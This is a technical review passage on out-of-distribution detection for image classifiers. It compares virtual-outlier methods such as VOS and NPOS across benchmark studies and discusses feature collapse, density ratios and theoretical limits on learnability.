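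NPOS had near-OOD AUROCs of 89.78%, 78.35% and 79.40% on the three datasets. It beat softmax confidence only on CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better still (90.64%), and trailed softmax confidence by 3.9 points on ImageNet-200. But on far-OOD images with ImageNet-200, NPOS reached 94.49%, the highest in the main results for any method without real outliers. A classifier trained without outliers on images mixed with fractals, the first step of ARES, reached 95.01% when combined with the ASH score.

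Real outliers helped most when they resembled the test images. For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that are similar to those in Tiny ImageNet but do not overlap with them. This made outlier exposure much better on near-OOD images. With ImageNet-200, outlier exposure was worse than softmax confidence on far-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K. The best far-OOD result on that dataset was 96.05%, from ASH applied to a classifier trained with AugMix, a data augmentation method. ASH reached 95.74% on an ordinary pretrained classifier.

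### Tests by the authors of newer methods

Most other results for VOS and NPOS come from papers that propose a competing method. Their authors have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so the comparison between VOS and NPOS in each paper is probably more reliable than the new method's lead. Each cell below gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in per cent:

| Source and new method | ID data | Network | VOS | NPOS | New method |
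|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, HamOS | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 42.37 / 91.42 | 14.39 / 96.61 | 10.48 / 97.11 |
| | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 58.55 / 81.40 | 51.41 / 81.02 | 46.68 / 83.64 |
| | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 45.96 / 87.92 | 50.41 / 83.45 | 44.59 / 88.59 |
| Jung and colleagues, ARES | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40 | 32.27 / 92.44 | 19.20 / 93.80 | 8.60 / 98.10 |
| | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40 | 71.64 / 80.84 | 49.12 / 84.41 | 38.13 / 91.21 |
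| *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40 | 36.0 / 90.77 | Not tested | 43.25 / 90.77 |
| | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40 | 67.5 / 80.76 | Not tested | 72.5 / 78.47 |
| | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 28.4 / 94.1 | Not tested | 27.6 / 94.3 |

The CIFAR tests in all three papers include textures and scenes. Li and Zhang add handwritten digits and house numbers, Jung and colleagues add house numbers, and the GCOS paper adds the other CIFAR dataset. The ImageNet tests use plants, textures and two scene collections.

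NPOS clearly beats VOS on CIFAR-10 in both papers that test it. On CIFAR-100, NPOS has a lower FPR95 in both papers, but its AUROC is no better in Li and Zhang's test. On ImageNet-1K, NPOS does worse than VOS on three of the four test sets and classifies 69.92% of ID images correctly, compared with 76.25% for VOS. In the original NPOS experiments on ImageNet-1K, which fine-tuned CLIP, NPOS had a slightly lower FPR95 than VOS.

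Li and Zhang's results for simple scores are consistent with OpenOOD's. On CIFAR-10, the pretrained classifier's energy score had an FPR95 of 41.85%, practically the same as VOS, and the nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 22.86%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of VOS was 3.1 points higher than that of the energy score but about the same as that of the nearest-neighbour distance.

It is less clear how much of NPOS's advantage comes from its outliers. CIDER, which also trains compact classes but uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 16.28% on CIFAR-10 and 49.64% on CIFAR-100. NPOS was 1.9 points better on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points worse on CIFAR-100. The two methods may differ in other details, but the comparison suggests that compact classes account for much of the gain.

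HamOS uses CIDER's loss and adds its own outliers. Compared with CIDER, it lowered FPR95 by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. Li and Zhang state their improvements as relative reductions, which can make them look larger. For example, their 27.17% improvement over NPOS on CIFAR-10 is 3.9 points, and their 2.98% improvement over VOS on ImageNet-1K is 1.4 points. Changing the test score had a much larger effect on ImageNet-1K, where HamOS's FPR95 fell from 44.59% to 25.55% with Scale, a score that rescales the network's activations.

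Jung and colleagues trained ARES for 500 epochs but most of its rivals for 100. When they trained ARES for only 100 epochs, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 13.51%, and its lead over NPOS fell from 10.6 points to 5.7. Their main comparison does not include the energy score or the nearest-neighbour distance, so it cannot show how much any of these methods improves on simple scores.

#### Near-OOD tests in GCOS

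The main experiments in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* use OOD images from the same domain as the training data. The coloured digits have the wrong colours, the dogs belong to other breeds, the industrial objects have defects, and the retinal images show other diseases. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

| ID data | Energy, no outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
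|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.60 | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Dog breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Industrial objects | 94.86 | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinal images | 69.74 | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

VOS gives large gains on digits and dogs, almost none on retinal images, and a loss of 14.5 points on industrial objects. The paper reports no standard deviations for VOS, so part of this variation may be due to chance.

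The comparison changes when GCOS's results are averaged over five runs, because VOS's single result is better than GCOS's mean on digits and dogs. GCOS's means average 91.4% across all four datasets, slightly below the 91.97% of NCIS, a competing method that generates outlier images. The main GCOS result on industrial objects is more than ten standard deviations below the five-run mean, so the two sets of results probably come from different setups.

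The baselines are also hard to interpret. On dogs, the largest logit had an AUROC of 58.42%, and the energy had 88.35%. With ten classes, the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.3, so such a large gap in AUROC suggests that the two scores came from different networks.

On retinal images, the GCOS outliers helped even with the logistic loss that VOS uses, raising AUROC to 80.05%. The weakness of VOS there seems to come from its Gaussian outliers. In object detection on PASCAL VOC, however, GCOS had a higher FPR95 than the published VOS results, by 3.8 points on COCO and 9.4 on OpenImages.

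#### Energy fine-tuning on unbalanced data

Peng and colleagues tested VMF-GOS on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class has a hundredth as many images as the most common one. They did not include VOS or NPOS, and they copied the results for energy fine-tuning with real outliers from earlier work. On the CIFAR-10 version, with a ResNet-18, average AUROC over six OOD test sets was 91.65% for VMF-GOS and 89.31% for energy fine-tuning. On the CIFAR-100 version, the figures were 77.05% and 71.10%.

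Much of the second lead comes from the small change that VMF-GOS makes to each test image before computing the energy. When Peng and colleagues used the ordinary energy instead, AUROC on the CIFAR-100 version was 70.29%, slightly below that of energy fine-tuning.

A single test set can also account for most of an average lead. On the CIFAR-100 version, VMF-GOS led outlier exposure by 4.1 points on average, but the lead falls to 0.8 points without the house-numbers test set, where VMF-GOS scored 98.38% and outlier exposure scored 77.61%.

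The logistic loss itself probably helped a little on this dataset. Adding it raised AUROC from 75.84% to 77.05%, an increase of more than two standard deviations.

### Why results for the same method differ

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, published FPR95 averages for VOS range from 22.47% in the original paper to 42.37% in Li and Zhang's. Li and Zhang's average has a standard deviation of 21.13 points across training runs, so chance alone could explain the whole range. AUROC varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.38. The few ID images with the lowest scores set the threshold for FPR95. If many OOD images score close to that threshold, a small shift in it changes FPR95 a lot.

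Network architecture and pretraining also matter. With ImageNet-100 as ID data, VOS had an FPR95 of 56.99% when Tao and colleagues trained a network from scratch and 19.16% when they fine-tuned CLIP. Its FPR95 was 28.4% in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, which started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. These differences are larger than most of the gains from changing how the outliers are made.

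An average over test sets also depends on which sets it includes. In the CIFAR-10 test by Jung and colleagues, VOS had an FPR95 of 8.38% on LSUN-C, a set of cropped scene photographs, and 45.98% on textures. Without LSUN-C, its average would rise from 32.27% to 38.24%. OpenOOD leaves out two older test sets of resized images because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. It also removes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes.

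Zhang and colleagues report that earlier papers sometimes tuned settings on the test data, which can make results look better than they are. OpenOOD instead uses separate validation images. For the CIFAR datasets, these come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the tests. Tuning this way still requires real OOD images, which users may not have.

For these reasons, comparing two methods within the same experiment is more informative than comparing figures from different papers. VOS and the energy score perform almost equally on CIFAR-10, both in OpenOOD and in Li and Zhang's test. On CIFAR-100, VOS leads by 1.6 points of AUROC on OpenOOD's far-OOD images and by 3.1 points in Li and Zhang's test. In the GCOS experiments on CIFAR-100, VOS trails the energy score by 1.8 points on textures and 0.1 on scenes.

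### Plant diseases

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested energy fine-tuning on photographs of apple leaves. The ID data were 15,675 images in five classes, healthy leaves and four diseases, and the network was a pretrained ResNet-18. The outliers used in training were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. Shah then tested the detectors on cars, textures and flowers, of which flowers are the most similar to leaves. All figures are in per cent:

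| Method | Cars AUROC | Textures AUROC | Flowers AUROC | Flowers FPR95 | Disease accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Energy score | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Separate two-class output per disease class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 21.2 | 92.3 |
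| Extra output for outliers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 94.4 |

The simple scores did worse than chance on flowers, so flowers usually scored as more in-distribution than leaves. Energy fine-tuning raised AUROC on flowers to 95.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Shah set the margins to the median energies of held-out leaves and outliers instead of copying the values from Liu and colleagues, so the margins suit this network's energy scale.

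The extra output did best by far. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound and excludes it from the ranking because it requires labelled OOD data. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same 1,600 photographs with the same outlier labels, so the exclusion seems unjustified. The extra output is a two-class branch that Shah trained on real images with binary cross-entropy (the logistic loss) to separate leaves from outliers. Its network started from general ImageNet weights instead of the trained leaf classifier, which may explain part of its lead over energy fine-tuning.

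The result shows how well the logistic loss can work when real outliers are available and the in-distribution data are narrow. Photographs of apple leaves differ from almost all other photographs, and the test did not include leaves from other crops or unknown leaf diseases.

### Unknown objects in street scenes

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can both find unknown objects and recognise them as unknown. Its own method, SynOE-OD, uses an image generator to paint unusual objects into NuImages street photographs, then trains the detector to draw boxes around these objects and assign them to an extra class.

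They compared it with VOS and with a detector trained only on known classes, using real street images with obstacles. For the second detector, they counted every detected object as unknown. The table shows the share of unknown objects that each method found, in per cent:

| Test set | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9 | 39.8 | 57.3 |
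| LostAndFound | 28.7 | 17.3 | 64.6 |

On RoadObstacle, VOS found 16 of 557 objects. VOS raised fewer false alarms than the detector trained only on known classes, but its average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, was lower on all three test sets.

Ilyas and colleagues explain that virtual outliers affect how VOS classifies a box but do not train the detector to propose one. If the detector treats a tyre on the road as background, VOS never scores it. The usual FPR95 tests leave out such objects, so VOS can do well in them and still miss most obstacles.

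The gap between VOS and SynOE-OD is probably too large to be explained by tuning, but the painted outliers may not account for all of it. SynOE-OD started from a detector pretrained on COCO, which includes animals such as sheep that also appear in RoadAnomaly. On known classes, SynOE-OD had slightly lower precision than VOS, with an mAP of 40.6 compared with 42.0.

### Altered inputs

Detectors can become much less reliable when an image is altered, even if it still shows the same thing. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, artistic versions and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID test data for ImageNet-1K. A detector should accept these images, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, because they still show known classes. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. For softmax confidence, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, largely because detectors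 tended to reject the altered ID images.

Adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to fool the network, are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues cite Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), who found that such attacks easily defeat existing detectors and that adding a detector gives attackers another target. An attacker may try to get an unfamiliar input accepted or a familiar one rejected.

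The ImageNet-1K results do not include VOS or NPOS, but nothing in the two-class loss protects either method against adversarial attacks. The level-set theorem limits the average error over random outliers, while an attacker looks for specific inputs that the network gets wrong. Virtual outliers help little because they do not train the earlier layers to resist changes to the image.

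## Is low density the same as being out of distribution?

Low density and being out of distribution are different properties. An unusual photograph of a known class can be in-distribution and still have low density, and a new kind of object can fall in a region where the training data are dense.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical cat breed is 100 times as common as a typical dog breed. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed then makes dogs look more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help anyone who wants to detect horses. A coarser model, of dogs and cats as such, would suit that purpose better, but the user has to know which differences to ignore. (Yucen Lily Li, the first author, is not the Yixuan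 Li who helped develop VOS and NPOS.)

### What distance and uncertainty measure

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers trained only on the known classes. Some of these detectors measure how far an embedding is from the training embeddings, and others measure how uncertain the class prediction is. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity is the probability that an input came from a different distribution, and that small changes to the scores cannot fix this.

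A classifier can be uncertain about in-distribution inputs and confident about out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Many ImageNet photographs have ambiguous labels because they show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. When softmax confidence was used to detect OOD images, its FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD test sets.

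Distance in embedding space can't separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones when their embeddings overlap. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

To measure how much information the embeddings retain, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD embeddings. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. This claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one cannot.

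Even when an embedding contains the information needed to separate OOD data from ID data, a detector fitted only to ID data may not use it. Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose how many principal components of the embedding to keep, and this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

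Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in document classification, using measurements of how a document's embedding changes when parts of the network are disabled. For four document classes left out of training, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels had AUROCs of 95.9% to 99.2%, while a detector fitted only to the measurements of ID documents had 81.8% to 91.1%. In an earlier test, the detector had an AUROC of 32.6% for one class because that class had mistakenly been included in the training data. Removing it and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

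Such comparisons can also exaggerate the gap. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a classifier trained on one OOD dataset may learn to recognise that dataset rather than novelty, and still do well on held-out images from it. When the paper held out whole datasets, the gains from fitting to OOD data did not carry over. A linear classifier that has seen the test's OOD dataset is therefore an unrealistic standard for a general detector.

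### Feature collapse

The overlap between cats and dogs is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings as familiar ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes this to classifiers discarding much of the information in their inputs.

Suppose we describe each object by two numbers, a for how furry it is and b for the length of its muzzle. Cats cluster around (1, 0) and trucks around (−1, 0). A network can tell them apart with the one-dimensional embedding z = a, and keeping b would not lower the classification loss. Dogs cluster around (1, 3), far from all the training data, but they have the same embeddings as cats.

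Any function of z then gives dogs the same scores as cats, so a threshold that accepts 95% of cats also accepts 95% of dogs. Neither better estimates of p and q nor more virtual outliers can help, because the method creates the outliers in the embedding, which does not contain b.

One remedy is to make the network preserve distances. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, use a constraint of the form

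$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \le \|z(x)-z(x')\| \le L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from sharing an embedding. The embedding z = a violates it, because (1, 0) and (1, 3) are three units apart but have the same z.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD, one of their methods had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it. Another improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. Preserving distances between images doesn't guarantee useful embeddings, because two photographs of the same cat can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog against the same background.

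*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a partial check for collapse. Inputs with the same embedding have the same estimated density, so if the densities of ID and OOD inputs do not overlap at all, no tested OOD input has collapsed onto a tested ID one. Overlapping densities do not prove collapse, because different embeddings can have the same density.

### Larger models and real outliers

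Larger models reduce these errors but have not removed them. On images of unknown ImageNet classes, Li and colleagues found that softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 83.2% with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. Their linear classifier on the larger network's embeddings still had an AUROC more than five points below perfect.

The information a network retains depends on its training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score to embeddings from a smaller DINOv2 network. The score reliably detected images from other domains, with an FPR95 below 1% on five of six datasets, including food and colon tissue, and 7.2% on the sixth. It was much worse at detecting unseen classes within the same domain, such as new dishes, with an FPR95 of 63% to 100%.

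*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes the opposite failure. A classifier trained only on X-rays does not need to represent that an image is an X-ray, because that does not help it identify the disease. The paper proves that the embedding loses all such information under an idealised form of training that compresses the input as much as possible, though real networks may keep some of it.

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, using real photographs as outliers. It improved detection on most OOD test sets, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes that were altered or came from other sources, which a useful classifier should still recognise.

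Another experiment used a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. With only two outlier classes, this is a harsh test, but it illustrates how much the result depends on the choice of outliers.

### How far the objection reaches virtual outliers

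Li and colleagues did not test VOS or NPOS, but their objection about overlapping embeddings applies fully to both, because both compute their scores from the embedding.

The objection about irrelevant directions also largely applies. A two-class branch can learn to weight some directions more than others, but it learns this from virtual outliers. The outliers are built from the training embeddings and random noise, so they contain no information about the directions in which real OOD inputs will differ.

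Whether the objection about uncertainty applies depends on the score. The two-class loss in VOS treats an ambiguous ID image like any other ID image, so training lowers its energy too. But NPOS scores inputs by their largest softmax probability. An image halfway between two class prototypes scores at most 50%, so NPOS may reject a photograph of a cat and a dog even if both are known classes.

Training with virtual outliers need not reduce accuracy as outlier exposure does. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on a wide range of real images, which the two-class loss does not do.

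### A change of coordinates changes the density

Density has a further problem that would remain even if the embedding lost no information. Le Lan and Dinh show in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that rewriting the data in different coordinates can change which points have low density. If f is an invertible function, the density of the transformed data in one dimension is

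$$p_f(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Where f stretches the line, it spreads the data out and lowers their density.

Suppose the data are standard normal and f stretches the interval from −1 to 1 by a factor of 1,000, while shifting the rest outwards without stretching it. The point 0 stays at 0, and 3 moves to 1,002. Because f is invertible, the new coordinates contain the same information. But the density at the centre falls from 0.399 to 0.0004, while the density at the tail point stays at 0.0044, which is now 11 times as high. The densest region that holds 95% of the transformed data includes f(3) and excludes f(0.95).

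A different choice of f removes the ranking. If f(x) is the share of the data below x, the transformed data are uniform between 0 and 1, so every point has a density of 1. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the distribution unchanged.

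They argue that an ideal anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, because changing coordinates does not change the object. Although nobody would deliberately choose the strange coordinates in this example, ordinary choices such as camera settings and image processing also change coordinates, and a neural network learns its own. The argument shows that density's success depends on the choice of embedding, not that density fails in every embedding.

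#### Why the ratio does not change

If the outliers go through the same transformation, their density q is divided by the same slope, which cancels:

$$\frac{p(x)/|f'(x)|}{q(x)/|f'(x)|} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The table shows this for outliers drawn uniformly between −5 and 5 in the original coordinates. The last row instead uses new outliers drawn uniformly over the corresponding interval in the stretched coordinates, from −1,004 to 1,004.

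| | At x = 0 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| p, original coordinates | 0.399 | 0.0044 |
| p/q, original coordinates | 3.99 | 0.044 |
| p, stretched coordinates | 0.0004 | 0.0044 |
| p/q, outliers stretched with the data | 3.99 | 0.044 |
| p/q, new uniform outliers | 0.80 | 8.9 |

With the new outliers and equal weights, a perfect classifier rejects the centre of the data and accepts x = 3. Using the ratio therefore only moves the arbitrary choice into q, which is part of the definition of an anomaly.

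VOS fits its Gaussians to the embeddings, so rotating or uniformly stretching the embedding moves the outliers with the data. A nonlinear change, like the one in the example, generally alters the shape of the data relative to the fitted Gaussians, which changes p/q. What VOS treats as anomalous therefore depends partly on the learned embedding.

#### The ratio helps only if q is right

Li and colleagues give an example in which a wrong density model detects OOD data better than the true ID density does. The ID data are normal with mean 0, the OOD data are normal with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Ranking points by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that puts the ID mean far to the left fits the ID data very badly, but it reaches 92.1% because it ranks points as more likely to be OOD the further right they are.

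A two-class classifier trained on outliers from the true OOD distribution has an ideal score of 2 − 2x, which gives the same left-to-right ranking and the same AUROC of 92.1%. But if the real OOD inputs have a mean of −2 instead, the classifier's AUROC is only 7.9%, while ranking by the true density still gives 85.5%. Density is the safer choice here if the user does not know on which side the OOD inputs will lie.

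### What no learner can do

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method that trains only on ID data can succeed across a range of possible OOD distributions. They call the task learnable if some method's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of ID and OOD distribution under consideration.

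If the ID and OOD distributions are allowed to overlap, the task is generally not learnable. Suppose the ID data are uniform between 0 and 2 and the OOD data are uniform between 1 and 3. If 10% of test inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 2 and has an error of 5%. If 90% are OOD, that rule has an error of 45%, and the best rule accepts only points up to 1. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't help us choose between the rules.

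Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. With the normal distributions, if the OOD mean may be either 2 or −2, the best ranking for each case has an AUROC of 92.1%, but no single ranking can average more than 85.5% over the two. A method that sees only ID data must use the same ranking in both cases, so in at least one of them it falls at least 6.6 points short of the best AUROC.

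Requiring that ID and OOD data never overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues show that, under this requirement, fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so meeting it offers little reassurance in practice.

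#### Restrictions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any decision rule and let the required sample size depend on the distribution. Even so, the absence of overlap is not enough. The table shows what happens when they add further assumptions:

| Assumption | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD data do not overlap | No |
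| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the ID or OOD density is suitably smooth | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| They do not overlap, the ID region is convex, and the ID data have a density | Yes |

A simple method for the second row is to accept every point within τ of a training point. No OOD point can be that close, and the accepted region fills the ID region as the training set grows, though this can happen very slowly. If the ID data fill a cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 32 training points in two dimensions and about 3.9 billion in ten. Real data may need far fewer if they vary in only a few directions.

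These results are more encouraging for inputs very unlike the training data than for inputs that resemble it. Fang and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed under suitable conditions when a gap separates ID from OOD data. They call the feasibility of near-OOD detection, where the distributions may overlap, an open question.

The impossibility results also cover methods such as VOS and NPOS, since virtual outliers add no information about the real OOD distribution. Real outliers can add such information, but Fang and colleagues leave them out of their analysis because they may not be available in practice. The impossibility results are consistent with the level-set theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, which guarantees a small error only for outliers from the chosen distribution q.

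### What survives the objections

These arguments are strongest against the idea that an unusual embedding is anomalous in an absolute sense. A two-class loss does not depend on that idea, because it compares the data with a particular outlier distribution. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios partly because they make the assumed outlier distribution explicit. This advantage is clearest when the outliers are real images, which anyone can inspect. Virtual outliers have no corresponding images, so the assumption is harder to describe.

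Training with outliers can also change what the network represents. In the example of cats and trucks, suppose the outliers include real images of foxes with a muzzle length of about 3. If these images pass through the whole network, the network can lower the two-class loss by keeping b in the embedding, which would also separate dogs from cats. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, joint training with a two-class branch improved the classifier's own confidence as a detector on CIFAR-10, which suggests that such changes can be useful. Virtual outliers have no muzzle length and enter the network too late to restore b to the embedding.

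*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that OOD detection depended strongly on the combination of training strategy and detection method. Average detection performance first rose with classification accuracy and then fell. The failures that Li and colleagues found in particular classifiers therefore don't necessarily apply to every classifier. Li and colleagues call adding a class for other distributions the most natural remedy, provided that its training examples represent the OOD inputs users want to detect.

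A detector with an FPR95 of 66.5% still catches about a third of OOD inputs, which may make it worth using if a person can easily check the false alarms. But its mistakes are uneven across kinds of object. In the toy example, the detector could reject every aeroplane and still accept 95% of dogs, so a good average can hide a near-total failure on one kind.
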